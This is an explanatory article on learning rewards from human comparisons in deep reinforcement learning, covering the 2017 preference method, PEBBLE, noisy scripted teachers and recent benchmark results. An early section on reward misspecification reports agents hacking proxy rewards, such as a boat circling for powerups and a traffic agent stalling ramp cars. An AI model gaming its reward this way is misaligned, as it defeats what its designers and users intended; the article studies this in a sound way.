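# Query-free and query-driven reward learning from human feedback in deep reinforcement learning

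## Learning a reward from feedback, and when the questions are asked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the current state, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the last few frames of a video game, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward is the only description of the task that the agent gets. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

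Normally a programmer writes the reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead judge examples of behaviour, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions serve as the agent's reward. A query-free method learns the reward only from feedback that people gave before the policy began to train. In a query-driven method, people continue to answer questions about the agent's behaviour while the policy trains. The timing of the feedback affects how much human time a method needs and how far the learned reward can go wrong.

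### Why hand-written rewards fail

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled this approach up to deep networks, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write "the egg is scrambled" in those terms. People can still give feedback because they can recognise a well-scrambled egg. They don't need to be able to demonstrate the task, which helps when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours. But they cannot provide the reward at every step, because deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model learned from their feedback provides it instead, and in the 2017 experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment.

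Even when success can be written as a formula, the formula is often a poor training signal. An agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance. Designers therefore add rewards for things that usually accompany success, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the agent can collect these rewards without succeeding. The standard example, repeated in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is a racing game in which the boat spins in circles collecting "powerups" and never follows the track.

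Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward the agent trains on and what people want, such that optimising that reward produces behaviour people would judge worse. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training reward while lowering the true reward. In experiments, the "true reward" is the benchmark's own reward function, which the researchers hide from the agent and use to score it.

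A traffic simulation shows the difference between reward misspecification and reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained an agent to control a few cars joining a highway. They wanted to keep commutes short but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all vehicles. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck. The reward was misspecified as soon as speed replaced commute time, but the hacking appeared only when the network was capable enough to find this strategy.

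A faulty reward does not always lead to hacking. Pan and colleagues call any reward that departs from the intended objective "misspecified", whether or not it causes harm, and they built nine such rewards across four environments. Five of them led to a drop in true reward. One of the four harmless ones was for an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores by destroying enemies. The altered reward encouraged the agent to stay alive and shoot as little as possible. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their real game score.

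"Lowering the true reward" also needs a point of comparison, and definitions differ on which one to use. Skalse and colleagues compare pairs of policies. They call a true reward and its stand-in, or proxy, hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that the proxy ranks $\pi'$ higher and the true reward ranks $\pi$ higher. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is wrong but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, while the true reward ranks it below.

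This test is strict because, once the agent may choose randomly among actions, the only proxies that pass are constant ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. It also doesn't measure outcomes, since, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, a hackable pair may still yield a policy that does good. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, whose behaviour people had in mind when they chose the reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over what the base policy does. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy gives a policy with less true reward than the base policy had.

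Some papers define hacking differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the term whenever the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some state and action. This describes a fault in the reward, so the traffic reward could count as hacked before any policy had acted. It seems better to reserve the word for what a policy does.

### From comparisons to a reward

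The most common form of feedback is a comparison. A person watches two segments, which are clips of the agent's behaviour lasting a second or two, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. A request for such a comparison is called a preference query. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared segments more consistently than they scored them, especially on robot tasks.

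A comparison contains no number, so getting a reward out of it takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output at one step, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of those outputs over a segment $\sigma$. The predicted chance that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

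$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}.$$

Suppose the rewards in the first segment sum to 3 and those in the second to 2. The probability that the first segment is preferred is then $e^3 / (e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4)$, or about 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

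Training fits the reward model to the answers by minimising a cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{2} \mu(i) \log \hat p_i,$$

where $\hat p_1$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers segment 1, $\hat p_2 = 1 - \hat p_1$ is the chance for segment 2, and $\mu$ records the answer: $\mu(1) = 1$ and $\mu(2) = 0$ if the person chose the first segment, and one half each for a tie. In the worked example the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first segment and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer pulls harder on the network. Each update widens or narrows the gap between the two sums. If many people saw this pair and 73% of them chose the first segment, a gap of 1 would be exactly right; if 90% did, the best-fitting gap would be about 2.2.

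Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change the model's prediction about two clips of equal length. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues normalize the outputs to a mean of zero before the agent uses them. People also misjudge or misclick at some steady rate, even when one clip is far better, whereas the formula implies that they almost never err in such cases. The 2017 paper therefore assumes that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

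A deeper assumption is that every moment of a clip counts equally and that the reward at each moment depends only on the current state and action. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) dispute both parts in *Preference Transformer*, arguing that people react strongly to striking moments and judge what they see in light of what came before. Their reward model learns a weight for each step and takes the preceding steps into account.

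The timing of the questions matters because the reward model is trained to predict people's judgements on the pairs they labelled, but the agent then uses it to guide new behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to poor policies, and Laidlaw and colleagues treat learned rewards like any other proxy, as reliable on the labelled behaviour but often wrong elsewhere. Much depends on coverage, meaning how many of the kinds of behaviour a policy may later produce appear in the labelled data. A query-free method must get this coverage in advance, while a query-driven method can extend it as the policy changes but needs a person to remain available.

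### What "online" and "offline" leave unclear

Papers more often use the terms "offline" and "online", or "passive" and "active", than "query-free" and "query-driven". These terms conflate three separate choices: when people give the labels, who picks the items they label, and whether the items come from the current policy. In the 2017 method, people answer during training, an algorithm picks the pairs, and the clips show the policy's recent behavior. Other methods combine these choices differently.

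In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) let an algorithm choose its questions from a store of old recordings, an approach they call "offline, active". *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) describes the same line of work as querying the expert "in an online manner", presumably because the algorithm asks its questions as it goes along. Shin and colleagues list T-REX, a 2019 method, as online because its policy needs to act in the environment, although it learns its reward from ranked demonstrations and asks no questions during training.

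Researchers also use "online" and "offline" in other senses. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its field has no unified definition of the two terms, and that some researchers count training on a fixed reward model as offline while others count it as online. In robotics, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses "online" for questions that a system asks after deployment.

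"Passive" and "active" are also applied in opposite ways to the same two kinds of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues class demonstrations as active and comparisons as passive, because a demonstrator produces behaviour and a judge only watches it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) contrasts "passively collected demonstrations" with "actively queried preferences", because it uses the terms to describe whether the algorithm chooses the queries.

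"Query-free" and "query-driven" refer only to when the questions are asked. The description of each method also needs to state who picks the items and where they come from.

### Cases near the line

Shin and colleagues' algorithm chooses its questions from old recordings. It is query-free because the last answer arrives before the policy starts to train, so no answer can concern behaviour that the policy produces later. The procedure still looks interactive, since each answer updates the reward model and so influences the next question.

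*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents a variant that is closer to query-driven learning. Its algorithm first learns a simulator of the environment from the recordings, then asks people to judge clips generated in that simulator, choosing the questions based on which policies might turn out best. The method is still query-free, because it computes its final policy only after the questions end, but its questions are better targeted than most. How well it works depends on how reliable the simulator is, which in turn depends on how well the recordings cover the environment.

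Feedback that the agent did not request is harder to match to the behaviour it refers to. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watches the agent and gives it positive or negative scores whenever they see fit. The agent learns to predict the scores and takes the action with the highest prediction. On Tetris, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average by its third game. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to a deep network whose only input is screen images. Since people take time to react, it credits each score to whatever the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The network, $\hat H(s,a)$, minimises the squared error between its prediction and the score, weighted by how likely the score was to refer to action $a$ in state $s$.

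With 15 minutes of such feedback, their agent played Atari Bowling better than people did. Deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training.

TAMER does not fit either definition exactly, because the algorithm makes no queries but receives feedback while the policy trains. It resembles the query-driven methods in the most important respect, since the person can respond to behaviour the policy has only just learned. Unlike those methods, it has no queries to select, and human effort is more naturally measured in hours of attention than in number of answers. The predicted score is also not quite a reward, because the agent does not sum it over future steps. The agent considers only the score it predicts for its next action and relies on the person to take later consequences into account.

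Scores that people give without being asked can become outdated, because people tend to judge an action against what the agent can currently do. They may praise a clumsy step from a beginner but not from an agent that walks well. COACH, a related method, accounts for this by interpreting each score relative to the current policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this family of methods with recognising that human feedback is not a reward in the technical sense. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with these changing standards by converting live scores into comparisons only between moments that are close together in time.

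The last hard case is a reward that people taught by answering questions and that is later reused without them. *GUIDE* (2024) does this within a single run: a person scores the agent live at first, then a network trained to imitate that person takes over. More often, researchers freeze the reward model and train a new policy on it. The terms then have to describe the training run rather than the reward model, because the original run was query-driven but the new one is query-free, since every answer predates the new policy. Even so, the labelled clips come from every stage of an earlier policy's training, so they may cover a wider range of behaviour than a one-off collection would.

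Query-driven runs vary in how long questioning continues. Christiano and colleagues reduced the rate of questions over time, so that it was about half as high once training had run twice as long. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) observes that in methods with a learned reward, most questions come early in training. A method can still count as query-driven if almost no questions are asked in the second half of a run.

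### Test beds and scripted teachers

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of standard simulations. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and in its best-known tasks the agent must move a simple jointed body (a one-legged hopper, a flat "half-cheetah" or a four-legged "ant") forward. The true rewards are short formulas over positions, distances and speeds. The DeepMind Control Suite offers similar bodies, including a two-legged walker and a quadruped. In Meta-World, a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and sweeps objects into place, and studies usually report its success rate. The Atari games run in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment, where the agent sees the screen and the true reward comes from the game's score.

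Many such tasks can reveal part of the goal by ending an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies. An agent can learn from the ending alone that these events matter. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings so that feedback would be the only guide. In studies that keep them, the endings give the reward model some help beyond the feedback.

D4RL is a collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without any new interaction. It includes locomotion data from MuJoCo and AntMaze, in which a simulated ant has to walk through a maze. D4RL suits query-free methods, but Shin and colleagues found that many of its datasets are poor tests of a reward model. When they replaced every reward in these datasets with zero or another constant, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or better. A good score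 on such a dataset may therefore be due to good recordings, whatever the quality of the reward model. Shin and colleagues also identified the datasets where a meaningless reward does hurt performance, and results on those deserve more weight.

In most of these experiments, a scripted teacher answers the questions instead of a person. This program adds up the true reward in each of the two segments and prefers the one with the higher total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for using a scripted teacher. Human answers are too slow for comparing many algorithms over many runs, and a person's reward function can't be observed, so it can't be used to score the agent. With a scripted teacher, the same known reward function is used to answer the questions and to evaluate the agent.

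A perfect teacher is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues added five flawed ones. The first chooses between clips at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the second gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The third skips a question when both clips are poor, the fourth declares a tie when the clips are about equally good, and the fifth gives more weight to the end of a clip. The two query-driven methods they tested coped with ties and skipped questions but often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers.

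Real people differ from the scripted teacher in less regular ways. Kim and colleagues collected human labels for D4RL tasks and found that they often disagreed with the scripted teacher's. In AntMaze, for instance, a person notices which way the ant is heading, but the summed reward of a short clip can miss it. On some of the easier tasks, older kinds of reward model scored better with scripted labels than with human ones, so scripted tests overstated how well they worked with human feedback. Scripted tests can also understate performance. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of Kim and colleagues' reward model with an offline learning algorithm did much worse with a scripted teacher than with human ones.

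## Training that keeps asking: the method and its benchmark results

Most query-driven methods build on the one that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, which runs three processes asynchronously. The first runs the policy in the environment and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust it to collect more predicted reward. The second cuts short clips from this behaviour and sends pairs of them to the teacher. The third refits the reward model to the answers received so far. The reward can therefore change at any moment while the policy is training.

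### The 2017 loop in detail

The policy starts with random network weights. On the simulated robots, a quarter of all the comparisons use behavior from this untrained policy. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons come from it, and the reward model makes 200 passes over them before the policy starts to learn. Without this pretraining, the policy might learn to maximize the output of an untrained reward model and permanently settle into bad behavior.

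After that the questions thin out. On the robot tasks, the rate of questions after $T$ frames is proportional to

$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6},$$

which is half the initial rate after 2 million frames and a quarter after 6 million. The schedule is a compromise. Early answers give the policy something sensible to pursue, but some have to be saved for the situations that only a better policy reaches.

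The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the answers and holds out about 37% of the data to check for overfitting. If the loss on the held-out answers is outside the range of 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss, the program adjusts a penalty on large weights. The agent's reward is the average of the three normalised outputs. Disagreement among the networks also helps to choose questions, because it identifies pairs about which the existing answers provide little information.

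Assuming that one answer in ten is random changes the Bradley-Terry prediction from $\hat P$ to $0.9 \hat P + 0.05$, which limits the effect of a misclick. Without this adjustment, a wrong answer about two clips whose summed rewards differ by 20 adds a loss of about 20, and the network will change its reward estimates a lot to reduce it. With the adjustment, no single answer can add a loss of more than $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.

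On Atari, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, because the many old labels would outweigh the few that describe the policy's current behavior. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score, because the network could have read the reward directly from it.

### Results with a scripted teacher

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, and compared it with the same algorithm trained on the true reward. With 700 answers, it nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although its results varied more from run to run. With 1,400, it did slightly better, even though the answers contain no information that the true reward lacks. This is probably because the reward model assigns reward to whatever usually comes before high reward, so the agent is rewarded earlier.

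The seven Atari games were harder. The reward model had to work from screen images, and the budget rose to 5,500 answers per game. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers were enough for the agent to match or come close to one trained on the game's score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert it got close but took longer. It never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout, though it often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 to 50 points in Breakout. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random almost never overtakes another car, so a scripted teacher has hardly any progress to reward.

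In one variation, the scripted teacher reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of which of two clips had the larger total. Exact totals contain strictly more information, but the reward model did much worse with them on the robot tasks. The totals varied widely from clip to clip, which made them hard to predict, while comparisons smooth out this variation. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

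### Why a changing reward is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume a fixed reward function, but each refit of the reward model changes it. The agent's estimates of future reward become partly wrong, and the policy may already have stopped trying actions that scored poorly under the old reward model but would score well under the new one.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with the changing reward by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from behaviour that the current policy has just produced and then discard it. Every reward used in an update therefore comes from a recent version of the reward model. They used A2C on Atari and TRPO on the robots. TRPO also keeps each change to the policy small, which is normally enough to keep the agent exploring. It may not be enough when the reward changes during training, so the researchers adjusted a bonus for unpredictable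 behaviour, the only TRPO setting they changed.

The drawback is waste. An on-policy agent needs a great deal of fresh experience, and the teacher has to supervise it for longer. Off-policy algorithms keep every step in a store called the replay buffer and train on it many times over. A common one, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains a second network, the critic $Q(s,a)$, to predict the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It draws random steps from the buffer and minimises

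$$\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\gamma$, here 0.99, discounts later rewards. The trouble is $r_t$, the reward that the model predicted at the time the agent took the step.

Suppose a half-cheetah learns to slide along on its back, and the first version of the reward model gives this 0.6 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from sliding forever is $0.6/(1-0.99) = 60$. After the teacher answers more questions, the model lowers the reward to −0.3, and the return falls to −30. If half the sliding steps in the buffer still carry the old reward, their average reward is 0.15 and the critic's estimate approaches 15. The agent therefore keeps sliding, even though the teacher's answers have already made clear that it shouldn't.

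### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recomputing every reward stored in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. This takes some computation but no human time, and it makes off-policy learning usable with a reward that keeps changing.

They also changed how training starts. A random policy mostly twitches, and a teacher who compares two clips of twitching can't convey much. In PEBBLE the agent first explores for 10,000 steps without any feedback, collecting a reward for novelty:

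$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert.$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ among those in the buffer. The reward is high when the agent reaches a state far from those it has already visited, so the agent explores a wide range of states. The teacher can then compare visibly different clips from the first question.

The full algorithm goes as follows:

1. Explore using the novelty reward, and store every step in the buffer.
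2. Every $K$ steps, pick $M$ pairs of segments from the buffer, ask the teacher about each pair, and add the answers to the data set.
3. Refit the reward model, again an ensemble of three networks, to all the answers so far.
4. Relabel the whole buffer with the new reward model.
5. Act with the current policy, store each new step with its predicted reward, and train the critic and the policy on random batches from the buffer.
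6. Return to step 2 until the feedback budget runs out, then continue with step 5 alone.

On Walker and Cheetah, two of the three locomotion tasks, $K$ was 20,000 steps and the budget covered ten sessions of 40, 70 or 140 questions, so the teacher finished after roughly 200,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the 2017 method, which they rebuilt on PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. They tested both on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, and the older method received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The older method did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers.

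Measuring each method against its own ceiling matters because SAC learns faster than PPO from any reward, so a direct comparison of scores would count that difference as part of PEBBLE's advantage. Tests that remove parts of the method show more clearly where the gain came from. On Quadruped, relabelling improved the results significantly and the exploration phase improved them further. Exploration also helped the older method on Walker and Quadruped, so part of PEBBLE's advantage doesn't depend on off-policy learning.

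PEBBLE also matched SAC with the true reward on six Meta-World tasks, but it needed much more feedback. Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button took budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 answers. Opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole took 25,000 to 50,000. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and at that pace 50,000 answers would take 42 to 69 hours. The PEBBLE researchers had made these tasks harder by randomising the starting positions and goals. Even so, the claim that PEBBLE needs little feedback holds far better for walking robots than for robot arms.

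### Teachers that give wrong answers

All these results assume a teacher who never errs. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues built their flawed teachers from a single formula. For segments of $H$ steps with true reward $r$, the teacher prefers segment $i$ to segment $j$ with probability

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big)}.$$

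The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity it always picks the one with the higher total reward. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. The program then reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$. Each flawed teacher differs from the perfect one in only one way. In the table, $R_i$ is the total true reward of clip $i$.

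| Teacher | Change from the perfect teacher | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$) | always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | no answer if $\max(R_0, R_1) < \delta$ | ignores pairs of poor clips |
| Equal | tie if $\lvert R_1 - R_0 \rvert < \delta$ | declares close pairs equal |
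| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The threshold $\delta$ is a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip. If the policy scores 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 30 on average, so $\delta$ is 3. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the Skip teacher becomes more demanding. The Myopic teacher is more extreme than its value of 0.9 suggests, because the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

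Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method with these teachers on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into. PEBBLE performed better in most cases, by the widest margin on the robot arm tasks. On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the perfect one. One possible reason is that a forced choice between two nearly identical clips trains the reward model to treat them as more different than they are.

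The two teachers that often did serious harm, Stoc and Mistake, err in different ways. Stoc is most likely to err when the two totals are close, where a wrong answer matters little. But it errs much more often early in training, because a weak policy earns so little reward that most pairs are close. With totals of 2.0 and 1.5, for example, it has only a 62% chance of being right. Mistake reverses one answer in ten, in obvious cases as often as in close ones, so it may rank falling over above walking.

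In principle, a reward model should tolerate such errors. If a teacher reverses one answer in ten at random, the best-fitting reward difference between a clearly good clip and a clearly bad one shrinks to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, but the good clip still scores higher. This requires many answers about similar pairs, and with only a few hundred answers in total, a flexible network can probably fit the wrong ones too. Lee and colleagues trained the model towards 95% confidence in each answer instead of certainty, a remedy closely related to the 2017 assumption of 10% random answers, and found only a marginal gain on Walker.

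With a perfect teacher and a fixed total number of questions, PEBBLE performed about equally well on most tasks whether it asked them at a steady, falling or rising rate. The falling rate used in the 2017 method therefore seems not to matter much, at least when the agent explores before the first question.

Later methods handle random errors much better. RIME, a 2024 method, trains on answers that roughly agree with the reward model's predictions and reverses some that disagree strongly. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) train three reward models at once, using the answers each model fits most easily to train another. They report success rates of up to 90% on robot-arm tasks with 40% of the answers wrong. Their method also uses one to three expert demonstrations, so the answers weren't its only source of information about the task.

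*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies errors that depend on what the clips contain, reports that these methods do well when every answer is equally likely to be wrong. A teacher who errs on the same kind of clip every time is harder to handle, because collecting more answers reinforces the error. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) runs PEBBLE with several simulated experts, some of whom systematically prefer the worse clip. RIME screens for scattered bad answers and cannot identify a bad expert.

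### Results from 2025 and 2026

The basic method remains competitive. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares a learned reward model plus PPO with a new method that learns from the same comparisons without a reward model, and finds the two comparable overall. On the two MuJoCo tasks, the reward model's average return was 2,371 on HalfCheetah, against 2,196 for the new method, and 1,827 on Hopper, against 2,114. The reward model was significantly worse only on LunarLander, a small spacecraft-landing task, where it could fit about 70% of the comparisons, compared with 99% or more on the MuJoCo tasks.

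PEBBLE is now the baseline that researchers try to beat, often by improving how the agent explores during training. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) traces this line of work. RUNE (2022) gives the agent a bonus for reaching states where the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ. QPA (2024) queries the teacher about behaviour close to the current policy's. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN, 2022) adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting critic matches the teacher's answers.

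*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reran these methods on six Meta-World tasks with a perfect scripted teacher and fairly small budgets. After a million steps, average success rates were 53% for PEBBLE, 53% for QPA, 54% for MRN and 60% for RUNE, so the improvements over PEBBLE had largely disappeared. QPA's success rate varied widely between tasks, with 90% on Door Lock and 26% on Window Close. This suggests that results in this field depend heavily on the choice of tasks and budgets.

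SENIOR reached 86% when built on PEBBLE and 97% when built on MRN, averaged over five runs. It selects pairs of clips with clearly different movements for comparison, and it gives the agent a bonus for visiting places that are common in the preferred clips but rare in its recent experience. The bonus fades during training. Ni and colleagues tried several rates of fading and reported results for the best one, so the gain might be smaller on a new task.

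A different way to save answers is to start from a rough reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to a reward that exists before training:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a)).$$

The starting reward $r^0$ can be a simple formula, such as the negative sum of the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal, or a function written by a language model. The teacher's answers train only the correction $r'$. With PEBBLE's feedback schedule, every version of this method beat PEBBLE on the Meta-World tasks. Rewards written by GPT-5 worked best on those tasks, but on walking tasks they led to slower learning than a hand-written formula. In the Meta-World tasks, distance to the goal already describes most of what the robot arm has to do, so the gain over PEBBLE shows how many answers it takes to correct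 a decent reward. Many of the tasks that motivate learning from feedback have no decent reward to start from.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, start with no reward and no recordings, and save feedback by planning. Their agent learns to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. At each step it imagines 512 candidate sequences of 7 or 11 actions, refines the best ones over six rounds, carries out the first action of the result and plans again. It chooses the sequence that maximises

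$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\mu^r + \lambda_r \sigma^r + \lambda_d \sigma^d\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu^q + \lambda_q \sigma^q\big)\right].$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward at a step and $\mu^q$ is the predicted value of everything after the plan ends. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment's response and the later value, estimated from disagreement within ensembles of networks. The weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically during training. The agent therefore seeks behaviour that looks good or that it understands poorly, and the teacher can judge the results. Once the budget runs out, planning stops and an ordinary policy network takes over.

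Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher. The table gives success rates averaged over the whole million steps of training, so a high number means the agent succeeded early. "Plain planner" is UBP2 without its uncertainty terms or its way of choosing questions.

| Task | Answers allowed | UBP2 | Plain planner | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
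| Window Close | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Handle Press | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Coffee Button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Faucet Open | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
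| Hammer | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

The plain planner is barely better on average than RUNE and MRN, which don't plan. Planning alone therefore explains little of UBP2's lead, most of which comes from how the agent explores and which questions it asks. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward hardly changed the average, which fell to 75.5. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the environment lowered it to 69.8, and removing the method for choosing questions lowered it to 69.3. The results were noisy, with five runs per task, but they suggest that seeing more of the environment helps more than exploring where the reward is uncertain.

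A method without planning did better than UBP2 when the agent had to learn Cheetah from camera images. Reversing the sign of the uncertainty terms after training, to make the agent cautious, cut the score on Drawer Open from 77.7 to 30.8, so the estimates are useful for exploring but seem to be a poor guide to danger. Nabail and colleagues prove that the method's total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if errors in the estimated values stay under control. The proof replaces the neural networks with Gaussian processes, a simpler kind of statistical model, and doesn't separately track the error from learning a reward through comparisons.

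The easiest Meta-World tasks now need only 500 to 1,000 answers, and 2,000 to 2,500 bring substantial progress on doors and taps. Drawer Open shows the largest saving. PEBBLE used 25,000 to 50,000 answers for it in 2021, and UBP2 does well with 5,000. Sweep Into shows no such progress. UBP2 mostly fails there with 5,000 answers, while PEBBLE matched the true reward with at least five times as many. These comparisons are rough because the set-ups differ. Budgets for walking robots have changed less. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* still tests Walker with 500 to 5,000 answers, a range that includes PEBBLE's 1,400.

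### The limits of scripted teachers

Experiments with a scripted teacher can test only whether a method recovers a reward function that someone has already written down. Christiano and colleagues point out that the true rewards in their robot tasks were all second-degree polynomials of the agent's observations, so a much simpler reward model would have been enough. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the method can learn goals that are hard to write down, such as scrambling an egg well.

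The scripted teacher also uses information that people can't see. The standard MuJoCo rewards include a penalty for large joint forces, which Christiano and colleagues removed because those forces don't show in a video. A scripted teacher can also rank two clips whose total rewards differ only in the third decimal place, while a person would call them equal or guess. Ni and colleagues note that choosing the clips on which the reward model is most uncertain may produce queries in which the robot barely moves. A person may well answer these queries wrongly, though the scripted teacher answers them perfectly.

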